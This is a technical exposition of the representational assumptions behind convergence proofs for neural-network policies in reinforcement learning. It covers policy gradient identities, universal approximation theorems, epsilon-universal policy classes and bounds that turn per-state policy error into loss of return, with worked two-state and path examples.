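# Representational assumptions behind convergence guarantees for neural policies in reinforcement learning

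## Policies, returns and the parts of a convergence guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. The rule it learns, called its policy, assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A neural network often computes these probabilities, and policy gradient methods train the network by nudging its weights in a direction that raises the expected reward.

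A convergence guarantee is a proof that such training ends at, or close to, a policy of a certain quality. Such proofs are hard to obtain because expected reward is in general not a concave function of the weights, and gradient ascent on a non-concave function can stop at a poor policy. Many authors address this difficulty by assuming that the network can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely. What follows from that assumption depends on a few definitions and two identities, all of which can be illustrated with a two-state problem.

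### A problem with two states

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over the first state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t periods away counts γ^t times as much as one now. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, one leading to each state. Written as rewards, staying on the left gives −1 per period, staying on the right gives 0, and crossing in either direction gives −2.

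The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that starts on the left. Always choosing left gives a reward of −1 at every step, for a return of −10, while always choosing right gives −2 on the first step and 0 afterwards, for a return of −2. Always choosing right is optimal whenever γ exceeds 1/2. For smaller γ, always choosing left is better because later penalties are discounted more heavily.

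Three functions describe a policy π in finer detail. The value V^π(s) is the return from starting in state s. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain or loss from taking a once instead of following π. The always-left policy has a value of −10 in the left state and −11 in the right state, where the agent first receives a reward of −2 for crossing. Choosing right once from the left state yields −2 + 0.9 × (−11) = −11.9, so its advantage there is −1.9, because the agent crosses and the policy then moves it straight back. In the right state, choosing right once has an advantage of +1.1 because it delays the crossing by one period.

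The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action. The share for state s is d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr(s_t = s). With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts on the left and always chooses right has a share of 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The return is the sum of the rewards weighted by their state-action shares, divided by 1−γ. Papers place the factor 1−γ differently, which matters when comparing their bounds. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) also multiplies the values by 1−γ, while most later papers do not.

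### Two identities

The performance difference lemma, from the same paper by Kakade and Langford, compares any two policies π and π′, however far apart. With J for the return, and with the values unscaled, it reads

J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A^π′(s,a).

The value of π minus that of π′ equals the average discounted sum of the advantages, measured against π′, of the actions taken while following π. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the proof line by line. The proof introduces a hybrid policy that takes its first action from π and then follows π′. The hybrid's value differs from that of π′ by the average advantage of the first action, and from that of π by γ times the average gap between π and π′ one time step later. Applying the same argument repeatedly to the remaining gap leaves only the discounted sum of advantages.

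The policy gradient theorem concerns small changes. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the policy its own function approximator, with parameters θ, and asked how the return moves with θ. With unscaled values and normalised shares, the answer is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s,a).

The gradient contains no term for the change in which states the agent visits, even though changing the policy changes those visits. The proof splits the derivative of a state's value into a part due to the changed action probabilities in that state and a part due to the changed value of the next state, then expands the next state's value in the same way, and so on along the path. Sutton and colleagues stress that this is convenient in practice, because the states the agent meets under its current policy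 already serve as samples with the right weights. Because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, their gradients sum to zero, so the advantage can replace the action value.

The two formulas look alike, but the lemma weights the advantages by the new policy's visits and the theorem by the current policy's. For a switch from always-left to always-right, starting on the left, the lemma gives 10 × (0.1 × (−1.9) + 0.9 × 1.1) = 8, which matches the rise in return from −10 to −2. Now let the always-left agent choose right with a tiny probability in both states. The always-left policy never visits the right state, so the advantage of 1.1 there has weight zero, and the theorem gives a slope of 10 × (−1.9) = −19. The full switch therefore raises the return, although a small step towards it lowers the return. Kakade and Langford saw this mismatch as a basic weakness of gradient methods,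 and much of the theory consists of conditions that limit it.

### What a search over parameters can reach

A parameterised policy class is the set of policies obtained as θ ranges over its permitted values. For a neural network, θ holds the weights and the architecture fixes the class. A table with a separate probability for every state and action can express every policy. A softmax table instead holds a score for every state and action, and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It can also express every policy in the limit, but it reaches a deterministic policy only as scores go to infinity. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call such classes complete and contrast them with restricted classes, log-linear or neural, which may not contain an optimal policy. The approximate counterpart of a complete class is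 an ε-universal class, which contains, for every policy, a member within distance ε of that policy in every state.

Bhandari and Russo restrict the class in their example to a single parameter: the agent chooses right with the same probability θ in both states. The restriction looks harmless, since θ = 1 is the optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and a start on the left, the return is

J(θ) = −10 − 19θ + 27θ²,

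a curve that sags in the middle.

| θ | Return | Where gradient ascent leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | stays at 0 |
| 0.2 | −12.72 | to 0 |
| 0.352 | −13.34 | stays: the gradient is zero |
| 0.5 | −12.75 | to 1 |
| 0.9 | −5.23 | to 1 |
| 1 | −2 | stays at 1 |

Gradient ascent from any θ below about 0.352 ends at θ = 0, where the return is 8 below the best in the class. The gradient there is −19, but the point counts as stationary for a bounded parameter because no permitted move raises the return to first order. The gradient is zero at about 0.352, which is the worst policy in the class. Knowing that a policy is stationary therefore tells us very little about how good it is, and stationarity is all that the classical theory guarantees. Sutton and colleagues announced convergence to a locally optimal policy for any differentiable approximator, but the result they state is that the gradient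 tends to zero. This more modest conclusion requires no assumption about what the class can represent.

Reaching a stationary point, reaching the best policy in the class, and reaching the global optimum (the best of all policies) are thus three different results. In the example, the best policy in the class is also the global optimum. If θ is capped at 0.9, the best policy in the class has a return of −5.23, while the global optimum still has a return of −2.

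When an agent nearly always goes left, the advantages are higher for going left in the left state and for staying put in the right state. The trap exists because no single θ produces both behaviors. Raising θ improves the agent's behavior in the right state but worsens it in the left state, where the agent spends nearly all its time. In general terms, Bhandari and Russo say that the policy class contains an optimal policy but lacks the one-step improvements of its other members.

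The trap remains when half the episodes start in each state. The return becomes −10.5 − 17.5θ + 27θ², which still slopes downward at zero. If each state also has its own probability, the trap disappears. Gradient ascent first raises the probability of staying on the right, and once that exceeds roughly 0.70, crossing from the left also increases the return. But if each state has its own probability and every episode starts on the left, always-left is again a stationary point, even though the class now contains every policy. The agent never visits the right state, so nothing it could learn there affects the gradient.

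### Three sources of error

Statisticians have long split the error of a trained predictor into approximation error, which comes from the choice of model class, and estimation error, which comes from having finitely many examples. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the error from approximate optimisation, and Bottou writes the total as a sum of three differences, one for each source. For policies, approximation error is the return lost because the class contains no better policy, optimisation error is the return lost because training does not find the best policy in the class, and estimation error is the return lost because the samples give incomplete information.

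With θ capped at 0.9, a run that ends at always-left falls 8 short of the optimum, of which 3.23 is approximation error and 4.77 is optimisation error. Without the cap, approximation error is zero and the whole 8 is optimisation error. Estimation error is zero in both cases because the gradients are exact.

In an example from Kakade and Langford, a row of states leads to a goal at the right-hand end, and two of the three actions move the agent left while the third moves it right. Under a policy that picks actions at random, the expected time to reach the goal from the far end is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps for size n, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. Until the agent has reached the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This is quite accurate as an estimate of the gradient's size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no direction in which to change the policy, and a richer network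 would not help.

The same authors isolate slow optimisation in another two-state problem, using exact gradients and a softmax table that can come arbitrarily close to any policy. One state offers a modest reward for staying, and the agent learns to stay there faster than it learns about the better state. The share of time it spends in the better state falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stays nearly flat for millions of units of training time before it rises.

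Two modifications of plain gradient ascent address such plateaus. One is the natural policy gradient, introduced in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001). It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so that the length of a step reflects how far the action probabilities move rather than how far the parameters move. Kakade found that this method cut the time to reach the optimal policy on the plateau just described by a factor of 10⁷.

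Entropy regularisation adds to the return a bonus for spreading out the action probabilities. This keeps a softmax policy away from nearly deterministic policies, where its gradient is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove their convergence rate for regularised softmax gradient ascent with a closely related term, a logarithmic barrier that penalises small probabilities more severely.

All three errors appear side by side in a bound that Agarwal and colleagues derive for the natural policy gradient. For two actions, and up to constants, the shortfall in return after T updates is at most

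√[(κ·ε_stat + D·ε_approx) / (1−γ)³] + 1/((1−γ)√T).

More updates shrink the last term, and more samples shrink ε_stat, the estimation error. Neither reduces ε_approx, which measures the error of the best available fit to the values, not to the policy. The factor κ is a condition number of the features, and D is the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. If training seldom starts where an optimal policy goes, D is large and even a small approximation error can cause a large loss in return.

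### From a good policy to safe behaviour

An argument that runs from the mathematics of policy classes to the safety of a trained agent has four links:

1. A good policy exists.
2. The policy class can represent it, or something close to it.
3. Training finds it.
4. What training finds behaves safely.

In a finite problem, a single policy achieves the highest value from every starting state at once. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus for this result. Problems with continuous states and actions require regularity conditions. Bhandari and Russo assume that, for every value function used to judge actions, some measurable policy picks a best action in every state.

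Universal approximation concerns only the second link. It is a property of the class and does not depend on training. Much of the theory uses it as a premise in proving the third link, but such proofs also need premises about where episodes start, how accurate the gradients are and how the parameters move. The two-state problem in which every episode starts on the left shows what happens when one of these other premises is missing.

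The fourth link differs from the first three because every quantity so far derives from the reward function. Suppose that crossing from left to right endangered a bystander and the reward function omitted this risk. Always going right would still have the highest return, so a proof that training converges to the policy with the highest return would show that it converges to a dangerous one.

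## What it means for a policy class to approximate every policy

Proofs that rely on the class being able to represent a good policy usually cite one of the universal approximation theorems from around 1990. Those theorems apply to functions that output a number or a vector, but a policy outputs a probability distribution. They also let the network's size depend on the function being approximated, while training uses a single network of fixed size. How far the theorems apply to policies depends mainly on whether the agent has finitely many actions and whether the policies switch abruptly between actions as the state changes.

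### The classical theorems

A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

G(x) = Σ_{j=1}^{N} α_j σ(y_j·x + b_j),

where x is the input, the α_j, y_j and b_j are weights, and σ is a fixed activation function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, takes σ to be continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. His theorem is that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some sum of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. Mathematicians call this approximation in the supremum norm, because it bounds the largest error anywhere.

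The proof is by contradiction and does not construct any weights. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well, then by standard theorems of functional analysis there would be a non-zero signed measure against which every σ(y·x + b) integrates to zero. As σ is made steeper, it approaches the indicator of a half-space, so every half-space would have measure zero. The measure's Fourier transform would then be zero, and so would the measure itself, which is a contradiction.

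Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the uniform result on every compact set for any non-decreasing σ that runs from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. They also proved a weaker result that covers discontinuous targets. Given any Borel measurable function (which includes practically every function met in applications) and any probability distribution over the inputs, some network stays within ε of the function except on inputs of total probability less than ε. Hornik (1991) extended the uniform result to every activation that is continuous, bounded and non-constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that, under mild regularity conditions, one hidden layer suffices if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials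 fail because a weighted sum of polynomials of degree k has degree at most k. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which is unbounded and very common in practice, meets the condition.

In all these theorems, the number of units can depend on the function and the tolerance. Cybenko places no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues leave open how many units a given accuracy requires.

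A network of fixed size cannot approximate every policy. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and a network with d hidden ReLU units computes the difference between their scores. That difference is piecewise linear with at most d + 1 pieces, so it changes sign at most d + 1 times. Suppose also that a continuous policy's probability for the first action alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 over d + 3 successive stretches of the interval. On at least one whole stretch, the network's probability is on the opposite side of one half from the policy's, and its L1 distance from the policy there is at least 0.8. A larger network could approximate this policy, but it could not approximate a policy with enough additional alternations.

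### Finitely many actions

With finitely many actions, the network outputs one score per action and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores f(a) give the target policy and the network's scores g(a) differ from them by at most δ. Each exponential e^{g(a)} is then within a factor e^δ of e^{f(a)}, and so is the sum of the exponentials, so each probability changes by a factor between e^{−2δ} and e^{2δ}. Adding the changes over all actions gives an L1 distance of at most e^{2δ} − 1, which is about 0.22 for a score error of 0.1 and about 0.02 for an error of 0.01. If the target policy varies continuously over a compact set of states and gives every action a positive probability, the logarithms of its probabilities are continuous scores, so by the classical approximation theorems some network matches them to within any chosen δ > 0.

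A softmax policy reaches a deterministic policy only in the limit, but a modest gap in scores brings it close. If one of m actions has a score k above all the others, the distance from the policy that always takes it is 2(m−1)/(m−1+e^k). For two actions, a gap of 5.3 gives a distance of 0.01. Where only a deterministic policy is optimal, no parameters attain the optimal return, and a convergence proof can at most show that the return approaches it. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (Chen and Dang, 2026) similarly proves that, although sigmoid and softmax output layers cannot produce the end points of their range, some sequence of ever wider networks with these layers converges in probability to a target that takes those values.

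If the number of states is also finite, one network of fixed size is enough. Hornik and colleagues show that a network with n hidden units can take any prescribed values at n distinct inputs. With n states, such a network can produce every table of scores, so it is ε-universal for every positive ε. The assumption is then literally true, but this construction requires as many hidden units as there are states, and a state described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible values.

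### Continuous actions

When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the policy is a probability density. The simplest choice is a Gaussian head, in which the network outputs the mean of a bell curve and sometimes its width. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the target policy steers to −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around each value.

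The L1 distance between two densities is 2 minus twice their overlap, the area under the lower of the two curves. A Gaussian centred on one peak overlaps with half of the target's mass, so its distance is 1. No other Gaussian does noticeably better. If its mean is at or below zero, its density decreases between 0 and +1, so the strip within three of the peak's standard deviations of +1 holds at most about 6% of its mass, and less if the peaks are narrower. The left peak therefore contributes at most one half to the overlap, and the right peak very little. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the target does much worse, with a distance of about 1.94, and two-thirds of the time it steers between the peaks, towards the obstacle.

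Richer heads can represent both peaks, at some cost in computation:

| Policy head | Distance from the two peaks | Density of a given action | Drawing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | about 1 at best | explicit formula | one pass |
| Mixture of Gaussians | near 0 with two components | explicit formula | one pass |
| Normalising flow | near 0 if the map is steep | formula from the change of variables | one pass through the map |
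| Diffusion policy | near 0 with enough accurate steps | expensive to compute | many passes |
| Energy-based policy | near 0 | known up to a constant | usually an iterative sampler |

A mixture of k Gaussians has the same problem as a single Gaussian when the target has k + 1 equal, narrow peaks. It covers only k of them, so its distance from the target stays at about 2/(k+1). Removing this error for every density requires letting the number of components grow.

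A normalising flow sends Gaussian noise through an invertible map that depends on the state. Because the map is continuous, it cannot split the Gaussian into fully separate peaks, so some probability remains between them. Keeping that probability to 0.005, which adds about 0.01 to the L1 distance, requires the map to stretch a noise interval of width 0.0125 across a gap of nearly 2, a slope of about 155. A diffusion policy also starts from noise but removes it in many small steps, each computed by a network. It can form several peaks without one very steep map, but the usual policy gradient estimate needs the probability of the sampled action, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy.

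The classical theorems apply most directly to energy-based policies. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a score f(s,a), and the density is proportional to e^{f(s,a)}. This is a softmax over a continuum of actions, and the bound e^{2δ} − 1 holds by the same proof with integrals in place of sums. On compact sets of states and actions, such policies can therefore approximate every continuous, everywhere positive density. The difficulty is that the normalising constant is an integral over all actions and has to be estimated in every state.

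### The ε-universal definition

The definition of an ε-universal class comes from Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, who use it in a duality theorem whose error term is proportional to ε. A parameterisation π_θ, with θ a vector of p real numbers, is ε-universal if for every policy π there is a θ with

max_s ∫ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| da ≤ ε.

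Paternain and colleagues call this requirement milder than uniform approximation, which has already been established for neural networks. This is correct as a comparison of norms, since two densities that are close at every point of a bounded action set are also close in L1 distance. But the classical theorems guarantee uniform approximation only for continuous targets, while the definition covers arbitrary probability measures on the action set. The definition also fixes the number of parameters p before it ranges over policies, whereas the classical theorems fix the target first and then choose the size of the network. A companion paper, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019), lets θ range over any Hilbert space, including infinite-dimensional ones. This avoids the objection about fixed size, but an infinite-dimensional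 θ no longer describes a network with a given number of weights.

Paternain and colleagues concede part of the gap in their discussion, writing that the parameterisations in the literature are not necessarily universal approximators of distributions, because the network generally outputs only a mean and in some cases a variance. Because of this limitation, ε cannot be much below 1 in the two-peak example with Gaussian heads.

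Richer heads do not make the definition workable, because it also covers policies that put all their mass on one action. If a policy always chooses the action 0.5, for example, any density, however narrow, gives that action probability zero. The policy and the density share no mass, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. With continuous actions, then, no class of densities is ε-universal for any ε below 2, and every class is ε-universal for ε = 2. A network that outputs a single action instead of a density has the same problem. If it outputs 0.5001, the distance is still 2, because the L1 distance does not depend on how close two different actions are. A transport distance, which measures how far probability has to move, would be 0.0001 here. But proving that a small transport distance causes only a small loss of return requires rewards and transitions that vary smoothly with the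 action.

Excluding deterministic policies from the definition would be awkward, since the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process can always be deterministic when an optimal policy exists at all. It would also leave a second problem, which arises even with two actions. Suppose that a vehicle brakes when an object is nearer than ten metres and accelerates otherwise. Let μ and ν be the action distributions on the two sides of the threshold. They share no action, so their distance is 2. A standard network's distribution p_s changes continuously with the state s. For a state s just below the threshold and a state t just above it, the triangle inequality gives

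2 = ‖μ − ν‖ ≤ ‖μ − p_s‖ + ‖p_s − p_t‖ + ‖p_t − ν‖.

As s and t approach the threshold, the middle term tends to zero, so the outer two must add up to nearly 2, and at least one must be close to 1 or larger. More units and larger weights narrow the strip of states where the error is large, but the largest error never falls below 1. Where k regions with k different actions meet at a point, the bound is 2(1 − 1/k). The same continuity can also cause collisions when the safe actions lie on either side of an unsafe one.

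A similar calculation shows that ε is a coarse measure. Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of the parameterisation in a grid world with four actions, using a softmax table and merging states into increasingly large blocks. The duality gap widened as the blocks grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. They describe the coarser tables as having larger values of ε. With the full table, ε can be as small as one likes. Merging just two cells raises it to at least 1, since some policy goes up in one cell and down in the other, and merging every cell raises it to no more than 1.5. Judged by ε alone, a table with one merged pair is almost as bad as one that gives every cell the same action probabilities. In the experiment, larger blocks did steadily more harm to the policies that matter for the task, but ε barely reflects this because it is a worst case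 over all policies and all states.

### Versions that hold

Apart from the case of finite state spaces, two weaker forms of the assumption have been proved. One restricts which policies must be approximated, and the other averages the approximation error over states.

A family of policies is equicontinuous if a common limit applies to how fast any of its members can change with the state. If there are finitely many actions and the state space is compact, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem implies that every policy in the family is close to one of a finite list of continuous policies. Each policy on the list can be approximated by a network of some width, and the largest of these widths is enough for the whole family, so a single network size works for every policy, as the definition requires. The argument extends to continuous actions if the densities obey a common limit in state and action together.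 Every policy used in a proof that relies on this result, including the optimal one, must belong to the family, which excludes threshold rules such as the braking rule.

Policies that switch actions at a threshold can be approximated if the error is averaged over states. Cybenko addressed the same difficulty in classification, where a network must assign each input to one of several regions. He observes that a continuous network must misclassify some inputs, but that a large enough one can make their total volume as small as desired. For a single closed region, he also constructs a network that errs only outside the region and within a chosen distance of its edge.

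For policies with finitely many actions, the result of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White for measurable functions leads to an explicit bound. Mixing a 1% chance of a uniformly random action into any measurable policy, deterministic or not, moves it by at most 0.02 in L1 distance and makes all its scores finite. Some network matches those scores to within 0.01, except on a set of states with total probability at most 0.01. The softmax bound limits the error to 0.0202 on the states where the scores match. The error on the remaining states is at most 2, which adds at most 0.02 to the average. The average L1 distance between the original policy and the network's is therefore at most about 0.06, and smaller tolerances make it as small as desired.

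The distribution for this average has to be fixed before the network, but the states the agent visits depend on the network's actions. An error in a strip of negligible probability is harmless only if the network does not steer the agent into the strip. Chen and Dang address this problem for a class of control problems with finitely many decision dates. In their numerical example, a pension saver withdraws money at each date and then allocates the rest, and the optimal withdrawal jumps between the permitted minimum and maximum. They assume that wealth is bounded, that it responds continuously to the actions, and that under the optimal policy it has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump.

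Their proof is by induction over dates. If the network's wealth is close to the optimal wealth at one date, then with high probability it is also away from the jumps, and there the network approximates the optimal action uniformly. The two actions are therefore close, so by continuity the two wealth levels are also close at the next date. The condition on jumps is easy to violate, because it fails if there is a jump exactly at the saver's initial wealth, which is a single known number, or if a rule keeps returning the state to its own switching point. Chen and Dang also assume that training finds the global optimum of the sampled objective, so their theorem covers approximation and estimation error but not optimization error.

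### How large the network has to be

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) gives an approximation rate for functions whose Fourier transform has a bounded first moment, which roughly means that rapid oscillations contribute little. A network with n sigmoidal units can approximate such a function with a squared error, integrated over the domain, of order 1/n, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many units. Functions that meet this condition are differentiable, so the rate does not apply to discontinuous policies.

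Optimal policies can be far from smooth even when the environment is simple. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem whose state s is a number between 0 and 1. There are two actions, and the next state is

2s mod 1 after action 0, and 2s + 2^{−H} mod 1 after action 1,

where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. For each action this is a piecewise linear rule with at most three pieces.

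In binary, doubling s and dropping the whole part shifts its digits one place to the left. The reward is essentially the first digit, minus a small penalty for action 1. If carries are ignored, adding 2^{−H} flips the digit that has just moved into place H. That digit later reaches the front and adds 1 or 0 to the reward, so the agent should make it a 1. The optimal policy therefore chooses action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. This digit alternates as s runs from 0 to 1, which gives the policy 2^{H+1} pieces. There are 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and more than 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99.

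Dong and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces exponential in H to earn even 92% of the optimal return. No network of constant depth and polynomial width has that many, but deeper networks can, since H layers of d units can produce up to (d+1)^H pieces. Dong and colleagues also tried a deep parameterisation that imitates repeated planning steps, but found it hard to optimise even on a toy problem.

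The effect also appeared outside the special construction, in some randomly generated environments with a horizon of 10 and at most four pieces in the dynamics. Of 1,000 fully random environments, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When the random process was designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one of these environments, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal action-value function had about 40,000. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict action values, failed to find a near-optimal policy there even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories.

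The piece counts reported by Dong and colleagues support a narrower reading of this failure than the fundamental approximation problem they see in it. A two-layer ReLU network with 16,384 units can have 16,385 pieces, which is too few to represent the optimal values without error but more than twenty times what the optimal policy needs. Some setting of the weights therefore yields the optimal policy with zero approximation error, but the method did not find it because it was fitting values.

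Planning can also compensate for a small network. If the agent uses a model of the dynamics to look k steps ahead, and uses the network only to value the states it would reach, the number of pieces the network needs in the constructed problem falls by a factor of about 2^k. In the random environment just described, three steps of lookahead were enough for near-optimal reward. The resulting policy depends on the lookahead as well as the network, so it belongs to a different policy class.

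It is uncertain how often real tasks behave like this. Dong and colleagues looked at simulated humanoid control, a robot hand turning a cube and several other benchmarks, and found none where a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal action values. The evidence is indirect because it rests on well-trained networks matching the best known performance, which may fall short of the optimum.

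Later work replaces the count of linear pieces with measures from computational complexity. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes environments where no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the optimal action values. A circuit that did so would also compute the majority vote of its input bits, which is known to be impossible for circuits of this kind.

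Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to policies. They construct an environment that encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. Networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the environment's rewards and transitions, but representing its optimal policy is NP-complete and, under standard but unproved conjectures about complexity classes, beyond such networks. The environment's states are finite strings, so the exact-fit theorem for n points does apply, but the number of hidden units it uses grows exponentially with string length.

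Feng and Zhong show that in a second family of environments, small networks can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal value function. A proof that assumes universality for the policy network therefore needs a separate justification for assuming it for a value network trained by the same algorithm.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

So far the network has received the full state as input. If the agent instead receives observations, and two different states look the same, a policy that depends only on the current observation must assign the same action probabilities in both. Even the best such policy can perform very poorly.

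Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button in an environment with two hidden states, A and B, that look identical. In A, red gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to B, while green gives a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. In B, green gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent back to A, while red gives a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that starts in A and alternates between the buttons, pressing red first, earns 1 in every period, for a discounted return of 10 when γ = 0.9.

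A memoryless policy can only press red with some fixed probability p. With x = 2p − 1, its return from A is x − 9x². The highest return is about 0.03, at p ≈ 0.53, and always pressing red gives −8. A network that maps the observation to action probabilities can approximate every memoryless policy as closely as desired, so its class is ε-universal for every positive ε when the observation is treated as the state. Yet no policy in the class has a return above 0.03. If the network also receives the agent's previous action as an input, the class contains policies whose return is as close to 10 as desired.

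## From an error in the policy to a loss of return

An ε-universal class contains a policy within L1 distance ε of the optimal policy in every state. An agent that follows this policy chooses actions with slightly different probabilities at each step, and each different action can lead it to states that the optimal policy would not have reached. The loss of return can therefore be much larger than ε.

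### The occupancy lemma

Paternain and colleagues bound this effect in a lemma about occupancy measures. Let π be the target policy and π_θ a policy within ε of it in every state. Write p_t(s,a) and q_t(s,a) for the probabilities that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t under π and π_θ respectively, and D_t for the L1 distance between p_t and q_t. The triangle inequality gives

|p_t(s,a) − q_t(s,a)| ≤ p_t(s)·|π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| + π_θ(a|s)·|p_t(s) − q_t(s)|.

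The first term on the right, summed over states and actions, is at most ε, because the policies are within ε of each other in every state. The second term sums to the distance between the two state distributions at time t. This distance is zero at time 0. At any later time it is at most D_{t−1}, because both state distributions result from applying the same transition probabilities to the state-action distributions one step earlier, which cannot increase the L1 distance. Hence D_0 ≤ ε and D_t ≤ ε + D_{t−1}, so D_t ≤ (t+1)ε.

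The occupancy measure ρ is the average of these distributions over time, with weight (1−γ)γ^t on time t. Therefore

‖ρ^π − ρ^θ‖₁ ≤ (1−γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (t+1) ε = ε/(1−γ).

In Paternain and colleagues' proof, the error can grow by up to ε per step, although they introduce the lemma by saying that the error does not accumulate over an infinite horizon. The total stays finite because discounting gives late steps little weight. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so the lemma is informative only when ε is below 2(1−γ), which is 0.02 for γ = 0.99.

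### The bound on return

The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1−γ. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

|J(π) − J(π_θ)| ≤ ‖ρ^π − ρ^θ‖₁/(1−γ) ≤ ε/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the accumulation of error and the other from turning an average reward per step into a sum. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100. Returns in such a problem range from −100 to 100, so a policy within 0.01 of the optimum everywhere might lose half that range. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε can be at most 0.0001. With two actions, this allows a shift of at most 0.00005 in probability from one to the other.

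A simple example comes close to the bound. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it stays on a path. The target policy always stays, for a return of 100. The network's policy slips with probability 0.005 at each step, after collecting that step's reward, and then earns −1 per step for ever. The L1 distance between the two policies is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. The return V of the slipping agent satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.995 V − 0.005 × 100),

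which gives V ≈ 33.8. The agent spends about a third of its discounted time in the fallen state, although it chooses correctly 99.5% of the time while on the path.

| ε | Chance of slipping per step | Bound on the loss | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 1,000 (no information) | 166.4 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 100 | 66.2 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 0.985 |

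The bound is too large for larger ε because an agent can fall only once. A slightly longer argument removes most of the excess. The two policies' actions can be drawn jointly so that, in any given state, they agree with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, and from then on the agent loses at most 2 per step. Summing over the possible times of the first disagreement gives a maximum loss of ε/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γε/2)]. For ε = 0.01 this is 66.9, so no problem can produce a much larger loss than the slipping example.

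The example also shows that the duality theorem Paternain and colleagues prove with their lemma is missing a factor of 1/(1−γ). Their proof replaces a difference in returns with a difference in occupancy measures but does not divide by 1−γ, so the printed error term is proportional to ε/(1−γ). Because the paper defines returns as unscaled sums, the term should be proportional to ε/(1−γ)². For instance, the class of all policies that give both actions a probability of at least 0.005 in every state is 0.01-universal, and its best member is the slipping agent. If the only constraint is one that every policy satisfies with slack, the printed theorem limits the shortfall to 1, but the actual shortfall is 66.

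### Closeness on average

The performance difference lemma gives a similar bound from a much weaker premise. With π_θ as the reference policy, J(π) − J(π_θ) is the average of Σₐ π(a|s) A^θ(s,a) over the states that π visits, divided by 1−γ, where A^θ is the advantage measured against π_θ. A policy's own advantages average to zero in every state, so subtracting Σₐ π_θ(a|s) A^θ(s,a) changes nothing. The sum becomes Σₐ [π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)] A^θ(s,a). The action value Q^θ can replace the advantage here, because the two differ by an amount that does not depend on the action. With rewards between −1 and 1, no action value exceeds 1/(1−γ) in size, and so

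|J(π) − J(π_θ)| ≤ 1/(1−γ)² · Σₛ d^π(s) ‖π(·|s) − π_θ(·|s)‖₁.

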